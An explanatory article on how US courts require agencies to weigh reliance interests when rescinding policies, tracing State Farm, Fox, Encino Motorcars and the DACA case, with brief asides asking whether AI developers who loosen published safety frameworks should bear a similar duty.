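# Reliance interests as a constraint on rescinding government policies and AI safety commitments

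## How American courts review a government agency's change of policy

A reliance interest is what a person stands to lose because they acted on the expectation that a policy or promise would continue. Under United States administrative law, a federal agency that reverses or withdraws a policy must consider the more serious reliance interests, and a court can undo the change if the agency ignored them. This duty rests on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and a line of decisions that includes the Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016) and *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). It binds only government agencies. AI companies also publish safety promises that other people plan around, but whether they should have a similar duty when they weaken those promises is a separate and unsettled question.

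A government must be free to change its policies, because elections, new evidence and failed programs all give officials reason to drop what their predecessors adopted. But people plan around what officials have announced. An employer sets wages based on the Labor Department's published interpretation of overtime law, and a car maker designs next year's models to meet this year's safety standard. Letting every resulting loss block a change would allow the first administration that adopts a policy to bind all later ones, while ignoring these losses entirely would make it unwise to act on anything an agency announced.

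Scholars disagree about how closely courts should review an agency's change of policy. Vester's *Turning Square Corners* (2025), a survey of four decades of decisions, cites Cristina Rodríguez for the view that demanding rigorous explanations can inhibit policy change and, with it, democratic politics. William Buzbee, by contrast, thinks the courts' consistency doctrines rightly check unaccountable shifts. Vester favors closer review.

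### Agencies, binding rules and guidance

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) defines an agency as "each authority of the Government of the United States", excluding Congress, the courts and a few other bodies. This definition covers the Department of Labor but not a corporation, which the Act defines as a "person". A "rule" is an agency statement, with future effect, that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. "Rule making" includes amending and repealing a rule as well as writing one.

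Only some agency rules are binding, meaning that they have the force of law. To make a binding rule, an agency normally has to follow a procedure called notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and lets interested people submit written data, views or arguments. After considering these comments, it issues the final rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, in most cases at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

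Guidance is a published agency statement of policy or interpretation that does not itself have the force of law. Examples include an opinion letter on who qualifies for overtime and a handbook for the agency's inspectors. The APA exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from notice and comment, so an agency can issue or withdraw guidance quickly. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, has observed that guidance is sometimes barely distinguishable from a binding rule.

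The Supreme Court's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn* (2015) shows how quickly an agency can reverse its guidance. In 1999 and 2001 the Labor Department issued letters stating that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. In 2006, at the request of a trade association, it issued a letter stating the opposite. In 2010 it withdrew that letter and returned to its first position. It did not use notice and comment for any of these steps. The federal appeals court in Washington had held that an agency must use notice and comment to revise a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for interpretive rules contains no such exception. The Court noted that guidance is easier to issue than a binding rule but lacks the force of law.

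Justice Scalia agreed with the result but argued that agency interpretations bind people in practice when courts will defer to them, as courts at the time often did. Even without deference, an employer with a letter from the enforcing agency has good reason to follow it when setting its payroll. People may therefore rely heavily on guidance even though they have no right to be heard before it changes. Their remaining protection is a court's review of the agency's reasons, which the Supreme Court in *Perez* named as one of the main constraints on an agency that changes an interpretation.

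### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

Courts conduct this review under section 706 of the APA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which directs them to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action that they find "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In practice, the court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision. The judges do not ask whether they would have chosen the same policy. If the agency fails the test, the court usually sets the action aside and sends the matter back to the agency, which may then try again.

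The standard form of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which is also the leading case on rescission, the withdrawal of an existing policy in whole or in part. An agency acts arbitrarily if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, if it "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", or if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. The court considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not reasons its lawyers offer later.

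*State Farm* concerned Standard 208, a federal car safety standard that required seat belts in all new cars from 1967. Too few people wore them, so the Department of Transportation turned to passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. These were airbags and automatic belts fixed to the door. In 1977 the department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

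The secretary of transportation suspended the requirement in 1976 because he expected the public to resist it. His successor reinstated it within months, to take effect in stages from the 1982 model year. In 1981, with the car industry in trouble, a third secretary reopened the question and NHTSA rescinded the requirement. By then the standard had been through about 60 rulemaking notices.

NHTSA based the rescission on a change in manufacturers' plans, not on a claim that the technology had failed. In 1977 it had assumed that manufacturers would put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40 percent. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly belts that owners could easily detach and leave off permanently. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, and that it would be unreasonable to impose a cost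 of about $1 billion for such an uncertain benefit.

Insurance companies challenged the rescission, and all nine justices agreed that it was defective because NHTSA's statement never mentioned requiring airbags alone. If detachable belts would not work, the agency had a reason to stop accepting them, but not to give up on airbags, which it still described as effective. Manufacturers argued in court against an airbags-only requirement, partly because airbags were hard to fit in small cars, but the Court declined to consider their reasons because NHTSA had not given them.

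The Court split five to four on detachable belts. The majority accepted that an agency may repeal a rule because it doubts the rule will work, provided the record supports the doubt and the agency explains it. Reciting "substantial uncertainty" was not enough. In the majority's view, NHTSA had overlooked that a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone detaches it. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, thought the agency's explanation on this point adequate, though "by no means a model".

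The manufacturers had also argued that courts should treat the repeal of a rule like a refusal to adopt one, which they thought called for much lighter review. The Court disagreed. An existing rule represents the agency's considered judgment about how to carry out what Congress asked of it, and repealing the rule reverses that judgment. An agency must therefore give reasons for rescinding a rule, just as it must for adopting one, and it must explain itself more fully than if it had never acted. But the Court also recognized that agencies do not make rules to last forever and need not examine every conceivable alternative. NHTSA had to discuss airbags because they were already one of the two ways of meeting the standard it was repealing.

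The decision required the department to consider an airbags-only rule but not to adopt one. After reconsidering, the department required passive restraints in all new cars after a phase-in that began in September 1986, as the Justice Department later told the Court. Manufacturers could still choose between automatic belts and airbags, according to another Justice Department brief.

The Court decided *State Farm* on the agency's reasoning, not on whether anyone had planned around the standard. Vester nonetheless reads it as protecting people who expected the safety rules to continue. He also finds that before 2020 the Supreme Court almost never used *State Farm* to strike down an agency's reversal, so its place in the textbooks overstates how often it stopped agencies from changing policy. The passage on reliance that courts now quote comes from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), and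 the Supreme Court repeated it in *Perez*. It requires an agency to give a more substantial justification when its earlier policy "has engendered serious reliance interests that must be taken into account".

### Chevron deference and its end

*Encino* also involved *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that no longer exists. From 1984, courts used this two-step test to review an agency's reading of a statute it administered. As the Supreme Court described the test in *Encino*, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If so, the court applied what Congress had decided. If the statute was ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have preferred another. The appeals court in *Encino*, a dispute over overtime pay at a car dealership, had deferred in this way to a Labor Department rule. The Supreme Court held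 that the rule deserved no deference because the department had reversed its position without the reasoned explanation that the change required. A rule adopted in that way is arbitrary and capricious and cannot carry the force of law.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision removed the deference at stake in *Encino* but left in place agencies' duty to explain changes of policy. That duty may matter even more now because, as Vester points out, when a statute expressly gives an agency the power to interpret it, courts are to apply arbitrary-and-capricious review to how the agency uses that power.

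The majority in *Loper Bright* argued partly that people could not rely on agency policy when making plans, because *Chevron* let agencies reverse themselves at will. Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, checked this against regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld between 2004 and 2024 as reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. They found that agencies often amended those regulations but rarely reversed the interpretations behind them. This is decent evidence that agencies did not constantly reverse themselves, at least on formal rules that had survived a court challenge. The study did not cover rules that no court had reviewed, or guidance like the mortgage letters.

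### Considering reliance, paying for it and being bound by it

People who object to a change of policy because they relied on the old one may mean that the agency had to consider their reliance, that it has to compensate them, or that it may not make the change. Suppose a supplier had built an airbag factory after 1977 because Standard 208 seemed to guarantee a market, and NHTSA then wanted to repeal the standard. Under a duty to consider reliance, NHTSA would have to address losses like the supplier's, decide how much weight they deserve, and explain why the repeal is justified despite them. It could then go ahead, and the supplier would bear the loss. Under a duty to compensate, NHTSA could go ahead if the government paid for the factory. Under a prohibition, NHTSA would have to keep the standard even if it no longer supported it.

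The Supreme Court held in *Encino* that agencies "are free to change their existing policies" so long as they give reasons and take serious reliance into account. In *Regents*, on the government's attempt to end the DACA immigration program, the Court called reliance "but one factor to consider", which other interests may outweigh. This duty to consider reliance does not create a right to payment. Section 706 lets a court compel agency action or set it aside, but not award money, so a person who wants compensation needs some other legal basis, such as a contract.

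Congress can give more protection than this. In *Perez*, the Supreme Court noted that some statutes, including the federal overtime law, contain safe harbors, which shield a firm from liability for past conduct that followed an agency's earlier interpretation. A safe harbor does not require the agency to keep that interpretation.

When a court sets aside a rescission because the agency failed to consider reliance interests, the agency can consider them and then rescind the policy. The old policy generally stays in force in the meantime, and an extra year or two may be worth a great deal to someone who depends on it, so people understandably mistake the duty to consider for a prohibition.

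AI developers now also publish policies that outsiders plan around. A developer's safety framework states which risks it will test for and what safeguards it will apply, such as the protections required before it releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer can amend the framework, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a commitment to pause development if safeguards fell short. Before a developer amends its framework, a legislature may have held off regulating, a customer may have signed a contract and an engineer may have taken a job, each partly because of the old text. They are in much the same position as an employer whose opinion letter the Labor Department has withdrawn. However, the APA gives them no claim against the company, which is a "person" under the Act and not an agency, so a duty to consider their reliance would need some other source.

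## Encino Motorcars: an industry that relied on a 1978 letter

### From late fees to a general test

The duty that the Supreme Court applied in *Encino* goes back at least to its 1996 decision in *Smiley v. Citibank (South Dakota), N. A.*, a case about credit-card late fees. The plaintiff, a California resident with two cards from a South Dakota bank, claimed that the bank's late fees were illegal under California law. Federal law lets a national bank charge customers in any state the "interest" that its home state allows, so the Court had to decide whether a late fee counts as interest. After the California courts ruled for the bank, the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who oversees national banks, issued a regulation that defined interest to include late fees. The plaintiff objected that this contradicted the Comptroller's earlier positions.

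The Court ruled unanimously for the bank. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency may contradict its earlier position, but that a change may be arbitrary if it is sudden and unexplained or "does not take account of legitimate reliance on prior interpretation". This did not affect the result, because the Court found that the Comptroller had not changed any official position. The plaintiff could point only to two letters, which contradicted each other, and the Court doubted that either had established a binding policy. It thought that the 1964 letter was too informal and that the 1988 letter gave only a deputy chief counsel's view about particular banks. A person who claims to have relied on an agency's policy therefore has to show first that the policy existed.

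The Supreme Court made reliance part of a general test for policy changes in *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts, and for years it had indicated it would not act against a single passing expletive. In 2004 it announced that even one use of such a word could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to two award shows that Fox had aired before the change, though it imposed no penalty. The federal appeals court in New York set the FCC's action aside. That court's precedents required an agency changing course to explain why its original reasons no longer held and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one.

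The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Scalia, again writing for the Court, pointed out that the APA does not distinguish between an agency's first action and a later one that undoes it, so a change needs no special justification just because it is a change. The agency must show that it knows it is changing position, and it may not simply disregard rules that are still in force. It must have good reasons for the new policy, and the statute must permit it. But the agency does not have to convince a court that these reasons are better than those for the old policy. Its deliberate choice to change is enough to show that it thinks they are.

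However, an agency must explain more than it would for a policy "created on a blank slate" when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or when people have serious reliance interests in the old policy. This is compatible with the rest of the test because an agency that ignores relevant facts acts arbitrarily whether or not it is changing course. An agency writing its first overtime rule has no pay plans based on an earlier rule to consider. If it reverses that rule 30 years later, employers across an industry may have built pay plans around it, partly because of what the agency announced, and those plans are relevant facts. This test is now known as the change-in-position doctrine, a name the Supreme Court used in 2025 in an e-cigarette case, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*.

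The FCC passed the test because it had openly declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law" and had given rational reasons, including that exempting single expletives would encourage more of them. The broadcasters could not complain that the FCC had punished them without notice, because it had not fined anyone.

Justice Kennedy cast the fifth vote but wrote separately that an agency reversing an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects the considerations that led to that determination. The four dissenters agreed, so the law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) counted a five-justice majority for this requirement. Kennedy had also joined the part of Scalia's opinion that rejected closer review of changes in general, so his concurrence did not replace Scalia's test. When Kennedy wrote the Court's opinion in *Encino* seven years later, he took the test from Scalia's opinion rather than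 his own concurrence.

### The overtime exemption and the letter

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 requires employers to pay covered employees at least one and a half times their regular rate for hours beyond 40 a week. In 1961 Congress exempted everyone who worked at a car dealership. In 1966 it narrowed the exemption to "any salesman, partsman, or mechanic primarily engaged in selling or servicing automobiles". The new wording left it unclear whether service advisors were still exempt. Service advisors meet customers bringing in a car, suggest repairs and sell them. They are salesmen in the ordinary sense, but they sell repairs rather than cars, and they do not do the repairs themselves.

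At first the Labor Department considered service advisors entitled to overtime, and in 1970 it issued a regulation, without notice and comment, that listed them among the employees who "are not exempt". A federal appeals court rejected this reading in 1973, and several trial courts followed its decision. In 1978 the department gave way, stating in an opinion letter that service advisors could be exempt and acknowledging that this was a change from the 1970 regulation. The department later recounted that the letter excluded warranty work from the exemption, because the person who sold the car had already sold the warranty. In 1987 it amended its handbook for inspectors to match the letter and promised to revise the regulation "as soon as is practicable".

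The Department of Labor proposed the revision 21 years later, in *Updating Regulations Issued Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2008), a package of changes to outdated wage rules. By then every court that had considered the question had held service advisors exempt, and the department proposed to write that result into its regulation. The National Automobile Dealers Association supported the change and told the department that the industry had relied on the 1978 letter. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, opposed it, arguing that Congress had intended a narrow exemption. The federation and other worker advocates also objected that service advisors merely coordinate between customers and the mechanics who do the work.

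In April 2011 the department abandoned its proposal and adopted the opposite rule, under which "salesman" again meant only someone who sells vehicles. The new text omitted the old subsection that had named service advisors. A government lawyer later told the Supreme Court that the omission was apparently a mistake.

The department left the 1970 regulation in place until the new rule, so a dealership that looked it up in 2000 would have read that service advisors were not exempt. The dealers had therefore relied on a letter and a handbook that contradicted a published regulation, although the courts had taken the dealers' side. The Supreme Court did not treat this contradiction as a weakness. The 1978 letter was certainly better evidence of official policy than the letters in *Smiley*, since the department had openly changed its position and then kept to the new one for decades.

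### What the dealers stood to lose

In 2012 five current and former service advisors sued Encino Motorcars, a Mercedes-Benz dealership in the Los Angeles area, for unpaid overtime. They said they had to work 11-hour days at least five days a week. The dealership paid them only commissions on the services they sold. The trial court ruled that the overtime exemption covered them and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, deferred to the 2011 rule and revived the case.

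The Supreme Court accepted that the industry had relied on the department's position since 1978. Dealerships and service advisors had negotiated pay plans on the understanding that the advisors were exempt, so a dealership could pay an advisor by commission and owe no overtime after 40 hours a week. If the exemption no longer applied, dealerships across the industry might have to rework these plans. Those that had not paid overtime could also face substantial back-pay claims.

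The Court acknowledged two provisions that might reduce the back pay. One is the overtime law's safe harbor, which requires the employer to have relied in good faith. The other exempts some employees of retail and service businesses if at least half their pay comes from commissions and their regular rate is more than one and a half times the minimum wage. The safe harbor would presumably not have covered overtime worked after April 2011, when the department announced its new position. The commission exemption could have, and the 2011 rule might have changed very little for a dealership that qualified.

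The evidence of reliance was thin. The Court cited the dealers' association's comment to the department to show that the industry had relied on the letter, and a brief that the association and others had filed in the case to show the likely disruption. It did not examine any dealership's pay plan or estimate what a new one would cost. FordHarrison, a law firm that represents employers, wrote after the 2011 reversal that most dealerships had considered their service advisors covered by the commission exemption. That is only the firm's general impression, but if it is right, many dealers would have paid their advisors the same way without the 1978 letter, and they lost little when the department withdrew it.

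### Why the 2011 rule failed

The department said that it had "carefully considered" all the comments. It noted that it had treated service advisors as exempt in certain circumstances since 1978, and that the dealers' association claimed to have relied on this. It explained its change of course in little more than a sentence, stating that "the statute does not include such positions" and that in some circumstances an advisor would not meet the exemption's requirements. It added that it considered its interpretation reasonable.

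The Supreme Court said an agency may choose a reading because it fits the words of the statute better, but must explain why it does. The department had not explained why Congress would exempt employees who sell cars but not employees who sell repairs. The AFL-CIO and others had offered arguments for that distinction, but the department did not say which, if any, it found persuasive. As in *State Farm*, the Court would not supply reasons that the agency had not given.

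Justice Kennedy, writing for six of the eight justices who took part, conceded that a summary discussion might be enough in other circumstances but found it inadequate here, "in particular because of decades of industry reliance" on the earlier policy. The Court therefore denied the 2011 rule *Chevron* deference and sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to interpret the exemption without giving the rule controlling weight.

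This was a limited victory for the dealership. The Court did not reinstate the 1978 letter or decide that service advisors were exempt. The dealership had not sued the department but had raised the flaw in the rule as a defense against its own employees. Because the employees did not object to that approach, the Court assumed without deciding that it was proper. The case still shows that an agency's failure to deal with reliance can affect a lawsuit to which the agency is not a party.

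### Ginsburg, Thomas and the second decision

Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Fox*, but in *Encino* she wrote a concurrence, joined by Justice Sotomayor, stressing that the *Fox* test still applied and that a change of position does not trigger stricter review. In her view, "reliance does not overwhelm good reasons for a policy change". Even if dealerships had to restructure their pay, the department could decide that the benefits of overtime coverage outweighed that cost. She doubted that reliance would prevent the department from reissuing the same rule with a proper explanation, since the safe harbor and the commission exemption might make the change much cheaper than the dealers claimed.

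Ginsburg also noted that the department had received "only conclusory references" to reliance in response to its 2008 proposal. She argued that how fully an agency must address reliance depends on how thoroughly people raise it, and that nobody can fault an agency for saying little about a matter commenters barely mentioned. This rule is sensible, and it means that people who want an agency to take their reliance seriously should tell it what they did because of the old policy and what they would lose if it changed. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the result in *Encino*, because the majority opinion, which Ginsburg joined in full, based its finding of industry-wide reliance on one of the comments she called conclusory. The dealers may have written so little in 2008 because the department was then proposing to adopt their position.

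Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, dissented. He agreed that the rule deserved no deference, so none of the eight justices thought that the department had explained itself adequately. But he thought the Court should have gone on to decide what the exemption meant, and he would have held that service advisors were exempt because they sell services for cars.

The Ninth Circuit again ruled for the service advisors, this time on its own reading of the statute, and in 2018 the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Thomas, now writing for the majority, reasoned that a service advisor was obviously a salesman and was also "primarily engaged in" servicing cars. He argued that the exemption plainly covered partsmen, who fetch parts for the mechanics and don't spend most of their time repairing cars either, so "servicing" had to include people who help with repairs without doing them.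 Ginsburg, writing for the dissenters, objected that Congress had exempted three occupations and the Court was adding a fourth.

Reliance played no part in this second decision, and the majority mentioned it only when recounting the 2016 holding. Yet the decision protected the dealers more than the duty to consider reliance could have. After the 2016 ruling, the department could still have tried again with a fuller explanation. It cannot do so now, because the Court has decided what the statute means and, since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's competing interpretation.

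### Changing one fact at a time

If the department had issued its letter in 2010 instead of 1978, it could probably have given a shorter explanation for its 2011 reversal, since the Court demanded a fuller one because of the industry's decades of reliance. The department would probably still have needed to say more than it did, because *Fox* requires good reasons for any change of policy and the Court found that the department had given almost none.

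The Court did not say how long a policy must last before reliance on it counts, or whether its age matters in itself. People have more time to build plans around a long-standing policy, but what they lose when an agency rescinds it depends on those plans. A dealership that signed a five-year pay agreement a week after a hypothetical 2010 letter might lose more than one that had renegotiated pay every January since 1978. The Court discussed the industry as a whole, so *Encino* offers no way to compare the two.

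Suppose the letter dated from 1978 but no dealership could owe back pay. The opinion gives some support for still treating the dealers' reliance as serious. Kennedy discussed the disruption to pay plans before he turned to back pay, and he did not withdraw his conclusion after conceding that the two provisions might reduce the liability. But the Court never had to decide whether reworking pay plans would have been enough on its own. Ginsburg's concurrence suggests that without back pay the department would have had much less to address.

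The Court also did not separate the cost of having relied on the letter from the cost of the new rule. A dealership that opened in 2012 would have had to pay overtime too, even though it had never relied on the letter. An older dealership's losses from reliance were the expense of renegotiating its pay plans and any commissions it had agreed to only because it expected to owe no overtime. These amounts could be much smaller than the industry's future overtime bill.

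A full explanation would have made the biggest difference. The department could have used the AFL-CIO's arguments to explain why selling repairs differs from selling cars. It could also have estimated how many dealerships would have to change their pay plans and explained why overtime for service advisors justified the disruption. The majority opinion and Ginsburg's concurrence suggest that such a rule would have survived arbitrary-and-capricious review, despite 33 years of reliance. The service advisors might then have won under the law in 2016, if the courts had found the exemption ambiguous.

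It is less clear what would have happened if the department had explained its reading of the statute thoroughly but said nothing more about the dealers. The main gap the Court identified was in the department's legal reasoning, and a better legal argument would have filled it. But *Fox* makes it arbitrary to ignore serious reliance. The department had not quite ignored it, since it had mentioned the association's comment. The Court plainly did not think this was enough, but it did not say what the department should have written about the pay plans.

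## The DACA rescission and the duty to weigh reliance

In June 2020, the Supreme Court explained more fully what an agency must do about reliance. The case, *Regents*, concerned the Trump administration's attempt to end Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), an immigration program. While the car dealers in *Encino* had stood to lose money, DACA recipients stood to lose their permission to work in the United States and their protection from deportation.

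### What DACA gave its recipients

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which enforces the immigration laws, created DACA with a three-page memorandum in June 2012. The program was open to people who had come to the United States as children without authorization, were under 31 in 2012 and had lived in the country continuously since 2007. Applicants also had to be students, high-school graduates or honorably discharged veterans, and have no serious criminal conviction. About 700,000 people joined.

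Each recipient received two years of forbearance, a government's temporary decision not to enforce the law against a person or class. In immigration law this is called deferred action, which means that DHS postpones someone's deportation and notifies them. Recipients could apply to renew it every two years. Separate regulations, some decades old, attached benefits to deferred action. Recipients who could show economic need could get a work permit, and recipients also became eligible for Social Security and Medicare. The 2012 memorandum dealt almost entirely with forbearance and contained only one sentence about work permits.

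In 2014 DHS tried to expand DACA and to create a similar program, DAPA, for up to 4.3 million parents of citizens and lawful permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued before either change took effect. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld an order blocking both, mainly because it thought Congress had not allowed DHS to make millions of people eligible for work permits and public benefits. It noted that the states were not challenging DHS's decision to refrain from deporting people, and that its ruling did not require DHS to deport anyone. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2016, which left the ruling in place without an opinion.

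After the change of administration, DHS rescinded DAPA in June 2017. That September, Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised the department that DACA had the same legal defects and that it should end the program in an orderly way. Elaine Duke, the acting secretary of homeland security, rescinded DACA the next day. Her memorandum summarized the court rulings and Sessions's letter and concluded, without further explanation, that the program "should be terminated". DHS would accept no new applications. Recipients whose two-year terms ended within the next six months could renew one last time, and the others would keep their status until it expired.

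### An option that Duke overlooked

Individual recipients, several states, the University of California and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, challenged the decision, and three trial courts ruled for them. One of those rulings led DHS to resume renewals in January 2018, as Dartmouth's *DACA Litigation Updates* recorded at the time. Most recipients could therefore keep renewing while the case proceeded to the Supreme Court.

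The government argued that courts could not review the rescission because agencies are generally free to decide against whom they enforce the law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because DHS had set up a program in which people applied for relief and those who received it could claim benefits, which went beyond declining to enforce the law. Under this reasoning, an agency might still be able to end a simpler non-enforcement policy, with no applications or benefits, without judicial review.

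The parties disputed how DHS had ended DACA, but not its power to do so. "All parties agree that it may," wrote Chief Justice Roberts for a majority of five. The Court did not decide whether DACA was lawful. By statute, the attorney general's legal conclusions bind DHS, and the challengers had not addressed how this affected their case. Roberts therefore took as given Sessions's conclusion that DACA was unlawful and asked what choices it left to Duke.

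Sessions's legal conclusion had left Duke an important choice. He had relied on the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which was about benefits. Even if DHS could not lawfully give recipients work permits and Social Security, it might still have been able to refrain from deporting them. Duke never discussed this option, and the Court found that she had repeated NHTSA's error in *State Farm*, where the agency had used a problem with automatic belts as its reason for abandoning airbags too. The government replied that DHS could reasonably regard forbearance and benefits as linked. Roberts answered "Perhaps," but wrote that a good reason for not separating them would not show that Duke had ever considered doing so.

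The Court said that this omission alone made the rescission arbitrary and capricious, so it did not need to address reliance to reach its result. It also held that Duke had acted arbitrarily by failing to consider reliance.

George Fishman, who writes for the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favors less immigration, opposes DACA but came to accept part of this reasoning. Fishman (2023), in *(Chief Justice) Roberts' Rules of Reliance*, argues that forbearance without benefits was also unlawful, because formally promising to ignore a violation differs from not getting around to prosecuting it. But he concludes that DHS's failure even to consider keeping forbearance is hard to justify, because the states, the Fifth Circuit and the administration had not clearly said that forbearance alone was unlawful. He still thinks parts of the opinion are wrong.

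### What the challengers said was at stake

The challengers argued that recipients had gone to college, started careers and businesses, bought homes, married and had children in reliance on DACA. They said that ending the program would also affect recipients' families, including 200,000 U.S.-citizen children, the schools where recipients studied and taught, and the employers who had trained them.

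The challengers and their supporters also gave figures for the economic damage. In a brief, 143 businesses estimated that employers would have to spend $6.3 billion to hire and train replacements for DACA recipients. The University of California said in its brief that removing recipients from the legal workforce might cost the country $215 billion in economic activity and $60 billion in federal tax revenue over ten years. State and local governments could lose another $1.25 billion in taxes each year.

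All of these claims came from one side of the lawsuit. The Court called them "noteworthy concerns" but did not decide whether the figures were correct. The Court had accepted in *Encino* that the industry relied on the 1978 letter, but in *Regents* it left the question of reliance to the agency, so it never found that any DACA recipient had a serious reliance interest.

The largest figure, $215 billion over ten years, is also a poor measure of reliance. Spread over 700,000 people, it comes to about $31,000 per person per year, roughly what a full-time worker earns at $15 an hour. It seems to represent mainly the work that recipients would no longer do legally. The country would lose that work even if no recipient had ever made a plan because of DACA, just as even a new dealership would have owed overtime in *Encino*. The employers' $6.3 billion is closer to a reliance loss, since a company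 that trains someone for several years expects them to be allowed to stay in the job. A student who borrowed money for a degree she could no longer use has an even clearer reliance loss, but the briefs' national totals do not show how many people were in that position.

### A disclaimer affects the strength of reliance

The government did not claim that Duke had considered any of this. It argued that she did not have to, because DHS had stated in 2012 that DACA conferred no substantive rights and had granted it for only two years at a time. In the government's view, these limits meant that recipients had no legally recognized reliance interests. Justice Thomas, who wrote the main dissent, agreed.

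Roberts answered that neither the government nor Thomas had cited any legal authority for the idea that such limits automatically rule out reliance, and that the Court knew of none. He called the limits "surely pertinent" to how strong the reliance was, but said DHS had to assess that strength before a court did, and Duke had not tried to do so.

The Court was right to separate whether recipients had a right to DACA from whether DHS had to weigh their reliance on it. The disclaimer meant that recipients could not sue to make DHS keep the program, but it did not change what they had done because of DACA or what they would lose when it ended. The dealers in *Encino* had no right to the 1978 letter either, and the Court still required the Labor Department to consider their reliance. If a disclaimer removed that duty, agencies could avoid it by adding one to every policy.

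The two-year term was probably the government's better point. Duke let existing grants run until they expired, so recipients lost only the chance to renew. Someone who had signed a one-year lease after receiving a two-year permit might have lost nothing, while someone with a 30-year mortgage had been counting on many renewals that DHS had never guaranteed. But DHS had designed DACA to be renewable, and a person who joined at the end of 2012 would already have renewed twice by the time Duke acted. That person had reason to expect a third renewal, although DHS might reasonably have given less weight to plans that depended on a tenth.

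The Court left these judgments to DHS, and even accepted that it might find recipients' reliance unjustified because of the limits in the 2012 memorandum. A disclaimer can therefore reduce the weight of reliance, perhaps to nothing, but the agency has to reach that conclusion itself and explain it. A court can then check whether the explanation is reasonable.

### Three steps

Roberts wrote that because DHS was changing an existing policy, Duke had to "assess whether there were reliance interests, determine whether they were significant", and weigh them against competing policy concerns.

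Whether people relied on a policy is largely a question of fact. For DACA, the department would have had to ask what recipients, and perhaps their families and employers, had done because they expected the program to continue. A recipient who trained as a nurse because she could get a work permit had relied on the program. A recipient who would have married the same person without DACA had not relied on it in marrying, though losing his status might be just as hard on his family.

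To decide how significant the reliance was, DHS could have considered how much people stood to lose and how far they had been entitled to expect renewals. The disclaimer and the two-year term would have been relevant here. The Court added that DHS might give less weight, or none, to reliance on benefits it considered unlawful. If the department had reasonably concluded that none of the reliance was significant, it would have had no reliance interests to weigh.

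If DHS found significant reliance on DACA, it had to weigh that reliance against its reasons for ending the program. The Court offered no method for doing so. It did not say, for instance, how many unfinished degrees would outweigh a preference for leaving immigration relief to Congress, and the two have no common unit of measurement. The Court called the decision difficult and said that making it was "the agency's job". It told agencies which questions to answer but not which answers would be wrong.

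### Ways to soften the change

The Court also pointed out that DHS did not have to choose between keeping DACA and ending it exactly as Duke had done. It could have adopted transition measures, meaning delays, exemptions, phase-outs or other steps that soften a policy change for those who relied on the old policy. Roberts gave several examples:

- Duke could have let more recipients renew, to give them time to reorder their affairs.
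- She could have set later end dates for people in the middle of a commitment with a fixed length, so that they could finish a degree, a period of military service or a course of medical treatment.
- She could have told immigration officers to give particular weight to a person's reliance on DACA when deciding whether to deport them.

Each of these options would have helped people whose losses depended on timing. A six-month extension would help a student one semester from graduation a great deal, but a homeowner with 25 years left on a mortgage much less. Keeping forbearance without work permits would have let the homeowner stay in the country, but they might not have been able to earn enough for the payments.

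"DHS was not required to do any of this," Roberts wrote. But it had to consider whether the recipients' reliance called for some accommodation.

Duke had already adopted one transition measure by allowing a last renewal for people whose status was about to expire, though only to help DHS with "administrative complexities". The renewals still damaged the government's case because they showed that the department thought it could temporarily continue a program it considered unlawful. Thomas argued that no amount of reliance could justify doing that. Fishman thinks the administration undercut this argument by planning a gradual wind-down, and that it should have tried to end DACA at once. An immediate end would have made the government's legal position more consistent, but it would also have imposed the greatest possible losses on the people who had relied on the program.

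### Why the Nielsen memorandum came too late

DHS had briefly addressed reliance by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The trial court in Washington had given the department 90 days to better explain why it considered DACA unlawful. In June 2018 Kirstjen Nielsen, Duke's successor, responded with a new memorandum. She repeated that DACA was unlawful and added that doubts about its legality were reason enough to end it even if it was lawful. She also gave policy reasons, including that relief for a whole class of immigrants should come from Congress and that DHS should send a message that it would enforce the law against everyone. In her last paragraph she acknowledged the "asserted reliance interests" and concluded that they did not outweigh her reasons for ending the program.

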